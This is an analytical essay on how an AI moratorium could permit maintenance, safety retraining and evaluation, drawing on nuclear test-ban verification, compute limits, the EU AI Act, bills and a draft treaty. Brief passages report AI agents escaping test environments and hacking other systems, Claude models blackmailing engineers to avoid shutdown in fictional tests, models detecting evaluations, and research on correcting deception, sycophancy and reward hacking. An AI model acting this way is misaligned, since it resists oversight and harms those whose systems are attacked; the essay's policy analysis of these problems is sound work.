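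Warheads need upkeep because their plutonium, explosives and tritium deteriorate in storage. An AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, stay the same indefinitely, but developers still retrain a model when somebody finds a fault in it or a new way to misuse it. This safety retraining resembles the work an AI agreement might forbid at least as closely as subcritical experiments in Nevada resemble nuclear tests, since it can use the same chips, software and staff as training for new abilities.

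Secrecy is less complete in AI than in nuclear weapons, because anyone with access to a rival's released model can test it, while nobody can test-fire a rival's warhead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests using independent tests to look for unexplained gains in ability, which could point to forbidden research. Unreleased models are much harder to check. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) showed that a sensor outside a chip could distinguish training a model from running a finished one, but such a sensor does not reveal what the training is for.

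The argument also works only if rivals want a ban. For this reason, Daley (2026) calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic" in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what the history of arms control means for AI. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A country that expects a lasting lead in AI has less reason to accept limits.

### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

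Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) made an early and fairly optimistic case for the comparison. Baker reviewed how governments had checked compliance with treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American–Soviet and American–Russian limits on weapons, and test bans. For each kind of agreement, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure.

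Weaker systems did worse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, at first concentrated on the sites that governments declared and missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq came close to building a bomb, and in response governments negotiated wider powers for the inspectors.

The good record rests on few attempts to cheat. Baker found only one state, Iran, that had pursued nuclear weapons under the strengthened IAEA rules, and inspectors detected undeclared activity there. He found no clear violation of a test ban, though he mentions a possible secret test in 1979 and acknowledges that the public would not know about a well-hidden violation. That caveat matters most for very small nuclear tests, which the monitoring network cannot detect, so the test-ban record is weak evidence that anyone could police an exemption.

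Baker concluded that the foreseeable difficulties of checking very large AI training runs could become no greater than those managed in nuclear arms control. This would first require developing ways to check chips without revealing their owners' secrets and setting up a modest inspection system that governments could later extend.

### Criticality and capability

The zero-yield standard bans experiments in which plutonium goes supercritical, a threshold that an experiment either crosses or doesn't. Governments that accept the standard agree on this threshold, even though inspectors may be unable to check whether an experiment has crossed it. There is no agreed threshold for AI capability, so proposals usually limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

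Inspectors could in principle count the operations, but the count is only a rough measure of danger, and it gets less accurate over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a ban starts at 10²⁴ operations. Two years later, developers could reach the same ability with about 10²³ operations at the slow rate, or 3 × 10²⁰ at the fast one.

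Testing the model itself does not solve the problem. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but failing to find that ability may only mean that the testers went about it badly. Scher writes that nobody can currently put a reliable upper limit on a model's abilities, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even if inspectors can confirm that a developer stayed under a limit, somebody still has to show that the limit prevents the harm.

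An exemption for AI research is harder to police because no clear line separates permitted work from prohibited work. The closest nuclear parallel is laser fusion, where the US government and its critics still disagree over what counts as a nuclear explosion.

### An experiment and a changed model

A subcritical experiment uses up a piece of plutonium but doesn't change the warheads in the stockpile. To apply the results, a laboratory has to make new parts, which takes years and money. Safety retraining involves no such delay, because it changes the model directly. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests might also make it better at programming, whether or not the developer intended that.

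This too makes the exemption harder to police. The new fuze on the W76 warhead showed that maintenance can add a capability. But a fuze is a separate part that outsiders can identify and debate, while an improvement from retraining is spread through the model's weights and is harder to single out.

Inspectors could keep a copy of the old model and give both versions the same tests. Their nuclear counterparts lack this advantage because nobody can detonate the same warhead before and after its refurbishment. Comparing the results would probably reveal large gains in abilities that the inspectors thought to test.

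Capability evaluation seems easier to permit when it only involves asking a model questions, because that doesn't change the model's weights. But evaluators sometimes train a copy further to bring out hidden abilities, and that copy may be more dangerous than the original.

### Test sites and data centres

The United States, Russia and China each have one main test site, which the other two can watch by satellite. AI developers have far more places to work. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how hard data centres of different sizes are to recognise from outside. They measure size in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, and take their counts from a 2023 study of data centres of every kind:

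| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Data centres above this size | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | No separate estimate | Little: hospitals and hotels have similar air-cooled chillers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | Almost nothing: it fits in a 12-metre container |

One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Research can take even less equipment. Scher cites a finding that developers had worked out about half of the innovations in two 2024 models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would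 eventually need more chips.

Hidden sites threaten the ban itself more than the exemption, because a developer that claims an exemption has declared its work and inspectors know where to go. But Daley explains that the same cluster may serve permitted research, paying customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Anyone who measures what its chips are doing could learn about all of these users, and better analysis of the data would reveal still more. The owner may therefore restrict access, which leaves inspectors less certain about what the chips are doing.

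Governments have an advantage in controlling AI equipment. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Baker notes that uranium sources and processing are much less concentrated. On balance, though, an exemption for AI research would be harder to police than one for nuclear experiments, because computing sites are numerous and have mixed uses. A developer could do the permitted work at a declared site and the forbidden part elsewhere.

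### State laboratories and companies

Governments control the weapons laboratories, but private companies build most frontier AI, which gives a government more ways to police an exemption at home. It can license, search and fine a company, and employees can leave and report what they saw. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, few enough to monitor, although monitoring them would help less if AI systems did the research. IAEA inspections already cover many private nuclear energy companies, so commercial secrecy isn't a new problem.

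Companies' motives make it harder to limit AI research to maintenance. A weapons laboratory can justify its budget by keeping old warheads working, but an AI company usually earns more from a better model, so it has a commercial reason to stretch the meaning of "maintenance".

Companies can also outbid the inspectorate for staff. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. A senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect AI to change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures.

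Private ownership probably makes it easier for a government to police how its own companies use an exemption. This helps a foreign government less, because it has to trust its rival to be strict with companies that the rival wants to succeed.

### Weights that anyone can copy

A subcritical experiment leaves contaminated debris in a sealed vessel and data in a laboratory's files. A spy who stole the data would still need plutonium, explosives and a factory to make a weapon, whereas a spy who stole a model's weights would have the finished product. Barnett puts the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. If a developer trains a forbidden model, it has no known way to prove to other countries that every copy is gone.

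This makes a research exemption harder to police in AI than in nuclear testing, because inspectors have to catch a violation early. Inspectors who measure plutonium debris months after an illegal nuclear experiment can still expose the cheater, who has gained only some data. A system that detects an illegal training run after somebody has copied the model "provides information, not a warning", in Daley's words.

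Digital records could help establish what work a data centre did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a time-stamped fingerprint of all data entering and leaving the data centre. The operator would later have to show that the declared work matches the record. The record would partly serve the purpose that debris serves in a nuclear inspection, but the proposal leaves open which work an agreement should allow.

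### Could inspectors check declared AI work?

Recent research is more hopeful about large, declared projects than about small, secret ones. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check the use of thousands of chips over several months:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
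- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The first three need substantial development before they could withstand a determined state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as usable now, although it takes too much labour to provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that such access can often make up for missing technology.

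The outlook for detecting secret projects is worse. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, because it needs relatively few chips and no other input with a notable physical footprint.

Even with good technology, governments would still have to decide how much certainty is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about acceptable risk. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, for which inspections mattered most.

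Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) found in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40 percent of 128 arms control agreements since 1817 had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The good record Baker describes is therefore less reassuring, because it comes from unusual cases in which governments had agreed to strong checks. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust, but he doubts that today's leaders would do the same for AI unless they thought it necessary to avoid a catastrophe.

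### The case against the analogy

Sceptics argue that these differences make the nuclear case a poor model. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that AI is much harder to contain because its development is spread over tens of firms and countries. Another objection published in the Bulletin is that AI has no dangerous step that can be separated out. A country can run nuclear reactors and promise not to enrich uranium, but the AI system that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that the comparison could make people overestimate what governments can control.

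The National Institute for Public Policy calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. This objection only partly applies to the proposals discussed here, which would count chips and computation instead of AI systems, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. But the institute is right that the same chips have many ordinary uses, which makes limits on them more disruptive.

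Defenders of the analogy make fairly modest claims. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that governments had done similar things before "to some extent", and warned his audience not to conclude that an AI treaty would be normal or easy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that no analogy is perfect but relies mainly on nuclear history, partly for clarity and lack of space. These are good reasons to choose an example, but they don't show that its lessons apply to AI.

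Hatz (2025) offers a stronger reply in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw on the nuclear case. She found that several of their uses for it do not require close similarity. Writers use the comparison to find concepts for thinking about rivalry, to make bold proposals easier to discuss and to learn from past mistakes. One such mistake was the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The test ban created a similar problem by favouring the country that had already done the most tests, and an AI moratorium could favour whichever country was ahead when it began.

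Hatz's reply justifies studying the nuclear case, but the prediction drawn from that case, that governments would argue over an AI exemption, does depend on similarities between the two. The prediction is still sound, because most of the differences give governments more to argue about. The nuclear powers still accuse one another of crossing a line that is defined by physics. A line based on AI capability would be easier to dispute and to cross without anyone noticing.

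The same differences make the successes of nuclear test bans a poor reason for optimism about AI agreements. Seismic stations can detect a large nuclear test from far away, but no comparable network can detect an AI training run.

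## What research do AI laws and moratorium proposals already exempt?

The European Union's AI Act exempts most research on a model until its developer releases it. A bill in the US Congress would forbid companies from even possessing some kinds of model. A draft treaty that permits training up to a fixed amount of computation falls between the two in strictness, as does a voluntary delay by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Most of these texts do not state explicitly whether safety retraining and capability evaluation may continue.

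### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of these texts already in force. Two paragraphs of its Article 2 exempt research. Paragraph 6 covers AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Paragraph 8 covers "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it reaches the market or enters service, but does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

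Paragraph 8 matters more to AI companies because a model they intend to sell never has science as its sole purpose. This paragraph exempts nearly all their work before release, regardless of its purpose or how much computation it uses.

In 2026 this exemption became the subject of a dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, Euronews had reported that the European Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think the research exemption puts such tests outside the Act, according to The Next Web's October article on the Euronews report, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned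 to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. This definition fits a planned trial but doesn't address a laboratory test that goes wrong, as the American nuclear safety test Coulomb-C did in 1957. A company whose agent escaped into somebody else's network can therefore say that it never meant to run a real-world test, even though the agent was in the real world.

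The Commission has better arguments than the escape itself. The exemption ends at release, so it can hardly cover later tests of a model that customers already use. Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if the Act did not apply before release. The companies can answer that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

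The wording alone probably favors the companies if they had never released the model, and the Commission if they had released it. The exemption does not excuse the hacking in either case, because paragraph 8 requires exempt research to comply with other EU law.

### The American bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far stricter bill in September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The ban would also cover AI that developers could "easily" modify to reach that level, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

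The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti gives the bill little chance of passing in the current Congress.

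The most contested part of the bill concerns "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill as defining these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. By its account, the bill lists six and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is getting round restrictions to hack into computers.

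Reason argues that this would outlaw models already in use. It cites the press release for the bill, in which the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason concedes that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly".

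The charge is convincing, based on the wording that Reason quotes. A ban on possession goes much further than the pause in *development* that the sponsors describe in their summary. They could reply that present models are already too dangerous, but that would be a reason to withdraw those models rather than to pause development.

The summary mentions no exemption for research, although one page might not have room for it. It does give the new department two tasks that imply some permitted work:

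- monitoring frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of their life
- supervising the removal of capabilities such as resisting shutdown or carrying out cyberattacks

Removing a capability from a model usually means retraining it, so the sponsors evidently expect some safety retraining to continue. But a company has to possess the model while retraining it, and that possession would be illegal unless the department's supervision makes it lawful.

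Evaluation raises a similar problem, because a developer that tests its model and finds a precursor trait has produced evidence of its own offence. A developer that avoids testing would still risk prosecution, since the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. A clause protecting developers that promptly report what they find would solve much of this problem.

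Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He told an interviewer it might win Republican support. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

### Two other bills

An earlier bill from Sanders does not restrict research. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Developers could still train any model in their existing data centres, so the bill needs no research exemption. An inspector could check compliance by looking for building sites. But the bill would slow AI only once companies ran short of computing capacity.

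Britain has a bill against superintelligence too. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction, drafted it and that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. The bill aims to prevent the development of "artificial superintelligence systems" in Britain and beyond. Private member's bills like this one very rarely become law.

### The draft treaty's compute limits

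*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California wrote, mostly avoids asking what training is for. It sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free, with no approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Legal with approval and monitoring |
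| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

Using existing models would remain legal, including some that would be illegal to train again. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

Maintaining an AI model includes correcting its behaviour in post-training, the further training that follows the main run. The draft articles set a lower cap for post-training, 10²³ operations. That is 2.5 percent of the computation DeepSeek-R1 took, so a developer could still retrain such a model on a modest scale. The cap applies whether the developer is making the model more honest or better at programming. The articles also let the coalition that runs the agreement grant exceptions for work such as safety evaluations and medical technology.

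The team admits that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, so it set the limits low. The coalition could lower them further as training methods improve, which would also reduce the amount of safety retraining allowed.

A further rule confines any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to monitored sites. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they reach 10²² operations in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in about four years. The chip rule therefore makes a forbidden run in an ordinary office very slow. It does much less to stop someone from training there for two months without the approval that the middle band requires.

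Compute limits can't stop developers from finding better methods, so the draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. The team calls these restrictions "narrowly targeted" but expects they may expand.

The question of purpose comes up again because a method for making models learn from fewer examples could be used for safety retraining as well as in the race to superintelligence. Inspectors would rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research.

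### Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called a full stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that developers can build it safely if they slow down.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the key paragraph.

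Anthropic took several other steps:

- It moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports.
- It stopped the general release of new advanced models for the time being, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
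- It promised a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that during those two weeks Anthropic will not use the model for research into more capable successors. The company calls this an experiment.

The postponement covers one large training run. Researchers can still run smaller experiments and post-train existing models, including to make them more capable. The 14-day wait instead restricts what researchers may use a new model for. They can use it for alignment work from the first day and keep using older models to improve future ones.

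#### How much time does this buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, ran the measures through its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results. The last two columns show the delay until AI can fully automate AI research and until it can do nearly all office work.

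| Measure | Dangerous capabilities | AI research automated | Nearly all office work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | No figure | No figure |
| 14-day wait | No figure | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | No figure | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay shrinks to two or three days because research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait has a larger effect, but its figures are based on Anthropic keeping to it the whole time AI is taking over AI research. The figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland stresses that the results are very uncertain, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

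Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing how much the delay sets Anthropic back, so he and Lifland can both be right. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if Anthropic has not made enough progress by January.

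A commenter on LessWrong wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and planned to spend these weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee. They may be able to tell whether the pause is real, but the public has only the company's word.

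Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related complaint about earlier slowdowns at Anthropic, telling Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Nuclear testing moratoria have the same weakness because the government that declares one also decides what it covers and when it ends.

#### Amodei's proposal for a law

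Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. His rule would bar the use of any new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to "enhance the capabilities" of future frontier models. He argues that a ban on all AI-assisted research would be far too broad, because companies have used AI for years in routine parts of their research, such as writing code to filter data.

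Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait. He is also more optimistic than Amodei about capping the computing power a company may use for AI research. Under such a cap, inspectors would not have to decide whether an experiment was about safety, but safety researchers might have to compete with their colleagues for chips.

### Five ways to write an exemption

| Method | Example | What stays legal | What an inspector has to find out |
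|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | EU Act, paragraph 6; Anthropic's 14-day wait | Science; research not aimed at more capable models | Why somebody is doing the work |
| Activity | EU Act, paragraph 8; Anthropic's pretraining delay | Research before release; everything except the postponed run | What kind of work it is, and at what stage |
| Compute | Draft treaty | Training below a limit | How many operations the run used |
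| Size | Rules that Anthropic has favoured | Work by smaller companies | Revenue or spending on training |
| Licence | US bill after its pause; the treaty's middle band | Whatever an authority approves | Whether the work matches the approval |

Exemption by size has had the least attention so far. Amodei told critics in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to favour smaller competitors in its proposals. According to Fortune (2026), he said that many of the rules the company had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, while others covered only the most capable models. Accountants can check revenue easily, but it is a poor measure of danger, because a small firm could improve a leading open model at a fraction of the model's original cost.

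An exemption based on purpose suits safety work best but is the hardest kind to check. Britain and France faced this objection when they wanted to exempt occasional nuclear safety tests. The AI texts also do not precisely define their key terms. The EU Act does not define "scientific research and development", and Anthropic has not published a test for when a model "advances the frontier". Neither "greatly accelerate" in the American bill nor "significantly greater capabilities" in Amodei's proposal has a numerical threshold.

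The draft treaty's rule on training is precise enough that a developer can calculate whether a run exceeds 10²⁴ operations. Its rule on research is vague because it depends on whether an idea "advances towards" superintelligence, which a developer can't calculate.

A licensing system lets an agency decide case by case, so the law doesn't have to define these words in advance. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure so that officials do not make arbitrary or secret judgements about which models to block. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. An agency could at least publish its reasons, so that later applicants could learn what the law allows. Licensing is less useful between rival countries, because each would have to trust the other's agency or agree on a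 joint one.

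## How could an AI moratorium define permitted maintenance, safety retraining and evaluation?

A moratorium could permit a short list of activities, require notice before each one, and limit the total computation that developers spend on changing a model. Tests before and after each change would help detect unexpected gains in capability. No single rule is enough, because safety work can use little computation and still make a model more capable.

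Existing proposals leave most of this question unanswered. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that only four set numerical limits on training, with caps on a single training run ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Only one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also sets a strict numerical limit on post-training, where most safety retraining happens.

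### Maintenance

Maintenance is work that keeps an existing model secure, running and up to date without making it better at general tasks. Security fixes to the surrounding software don't change the model's weights, so the agreement can set their training limit at zero operations. Inspectors could check that the weights are unchanged with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any weight does. Moving a model to new chips is slightly harder to check, because a different number format may round every weight and so change the fingerprint. Inspectors would then have to ask the model the same set of questions before and after the move and compare its answers.

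New chips can also make a model more capable without further training. If they run the model faster, the developer can run more copies or let it reason longer about each problem. A limit on training would not prevent this gain, so a moratorium would have to either cap the computing power used to run the model or allow the improvement.

Updating a model's knowledge raises the largest compute problem. Developers can often avoid training by letting the model look up recent documents. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, so training a model with a trillion weights on 10 billion tokens of new text would take about 6 × 10²² operations. That is more than half of what the draft treaty allows in one post-training run. The model could also gain new skills from the text, especially if it includes research on AI. A cautious rule would require lookup wherever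 it works and ban AI research papers from the training text.

### Safety retraining

Safety retraining is further training of an existing model to reduce a harmful behaviour that the developer names in advance and measures before and after. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) shows why released models may need it. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, which had been enough for chatbots but not for models that use software tools on their own.

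The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI behaved well in situations much like the test. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also included the reasons for behaving well cut it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of 85 million tokens cut it to about 1 percent. The team then tried conversations in which a person, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens of these worked as well as the 85 million, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit, whereas training on situations like the test had done little to improve behaviour elsewhere.

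An exemption that allowed only training closely tied to a reported fault would push developers towards the method that improves the test score but leaves much of the underlying problem in place. Developers should have to name the fault but be free to use training material that doesn't resemble it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The best methods closed between 26 percent (sycophancy) and 96 percent (reward hacking) of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. For all ten faults, they also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. These methods beat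 the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

Both projects used very little computation by the standards of a treaty:

| Training | Approximate operations | Share of the 10²³ cap on one post-training run |
|---|---|---|
| One method in the Chen study | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 0.001% |
| All 1,601 methods the agents proposed, at that rate | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4% |
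| Three million tokens of ethical advice | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.02% |
| 85 million tokens of test-like examples | 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.5% |

The last two rows assume a model with a trillion weights, because Anthropic does not publish the size of Claude. The table also leaves out the computation for running the AI agents and writing the training examples. Even so, a limit well below 10²³ would have allowed this work. Such a limit might not always be enough, because Chen and colleagues expect some harder faults to appear only when a model works for days, and researchers may need many long runs to find and correct them.

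#### Does safety training change general ability?

Safety training can reduce a model's abilities. Chen and colleagues tested each retrained model on knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and rejected a number of methods, including some from the human researchers, because they made a model clearly worse. But they checked only for losses. A method that made the model much better at mathematics would have passed, so their results do not show how often safety training adds ability.

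A moratorium would also need to check that updates don't make a model more capable, and simply reversing the study's statistical rule could let gains accumulate. The study's rule rejects a model only if its confidence interval, the range that allows for chance, lies entirely below the original's. Suppose a moratorium instead rejects an update only if its interval lies entirely above the previous version's. A model that answers 70 percent of 1,000 questions correctly has an interval of about 67 to 73 percent. An updated version that scores 75 percent has an interval starting at about 72, so it passes. A second update could reach 80 percent in the same way. Inspectors would catch the second gain if they compared every version with the original model.

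### Evaluation

Capability evaluation measures what an existing model can do. Asking a model questions or setting it tasks does not change its weights, so the main rule should concern containment. In 2026, AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems without anyone retraining them during the test.

Evaluators sometimes need to go further and train a copy. For example, they may want to know whether a thief could turn a stolen model into an adviser on biological weapons. The most direct way to find out is to try, but success would create a model that the agreement forbids. Nuclear safety testing carried a similar risk, as the Coulomb-C accident showed.

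The draft treaty deals with this loosely. Its exceptions for safety evaluations can cover supervised training runs above the 10²⁴ limit. The United States and China can each veto such an exception, but the treaty sets no maximum size for these runs.

The resources a thief would likely have suggest a limit on how much evaluators may train a model. Under the draft, anyone may train with up to 10²² operations without approval, so evaluators need to know what a model could do after that much extra training, and they rarely need more. They could work at a declared site with no outside connection, train one copy at a time for a listed skill, and delete it in front of inspectors. They should not use the copy for any other research. The site would have to prevent the weights from leaving, because nobody can prove afterwards that no other copy exists.

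### Why the compute limit has to be cumulative

The draft treaty caps each post-training run at a tenth of the cap on a full training run. Suppose a developer updates its model every month and uses the whole allowance each time:

12 × 10²³ = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Each run is legal, but together they exceed the 10²⁴ cap by 20 percent. Inspectors have to approve every run above 10²² and could refuse the later ones, but neither the definitions nor the article on training requires them to add successive runs together. Runs below 10²² need no approval, and about a hundred runs just under that size would also reach the cap.

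A cumulative rule would limit the sum:

C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ ≤ B

Here *C₁* to *Cₙ* are the operations in each run during the year, and *B* is the annual budget. With *B* at 10²³, twelve equal updates could use about 8 × 10²¹ operations each, about 16 times as many as the largest safety run in the table above. One refresh with 10 billion tokens of new text would use 60 percent of the year's budget, so the developer would have to choose its updates carefully.

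The rule must also define what counts as the same model. A copy should inherit its parent's total, or a developer could reset the total by renaming the file. A model made by merging the weights of two others should carry both totals. Failed experiments should count too. The agents in the Chen study tried roughly 150 methods for each fault, and a rule that counted only the successful one would leave out the rest of the search.

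### How a fixed cap weakens

Operations are a poor unit for a long-term cap, because developers learn to do more with each one. If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years *C* operations will achieve as much as *C* × *g*ᵗ operations did with the methods in use at the start.

The draft treaty relies on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. Applied to an annual budget of 10²³, that gives:

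| Year | Value of a fixed budget, in first-year operations | Budget that would keep its value constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 3 | 9 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²² |
| 4 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²¹ |
| 5 | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

In the fourth year, the maintenance budget alone is worth more than the original cap on a full training run. Over five years, it totals the equivalent of 1.2 × 10²⁵, twelve times that cap. If the annual gain were 60-fold, the highest estimate Barnett cites, a tenth of the cap would be worth the whole cap in under seven months. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk from AI very small, and over ten years even a threefold annual gain compounds to a factor of about 59,000.

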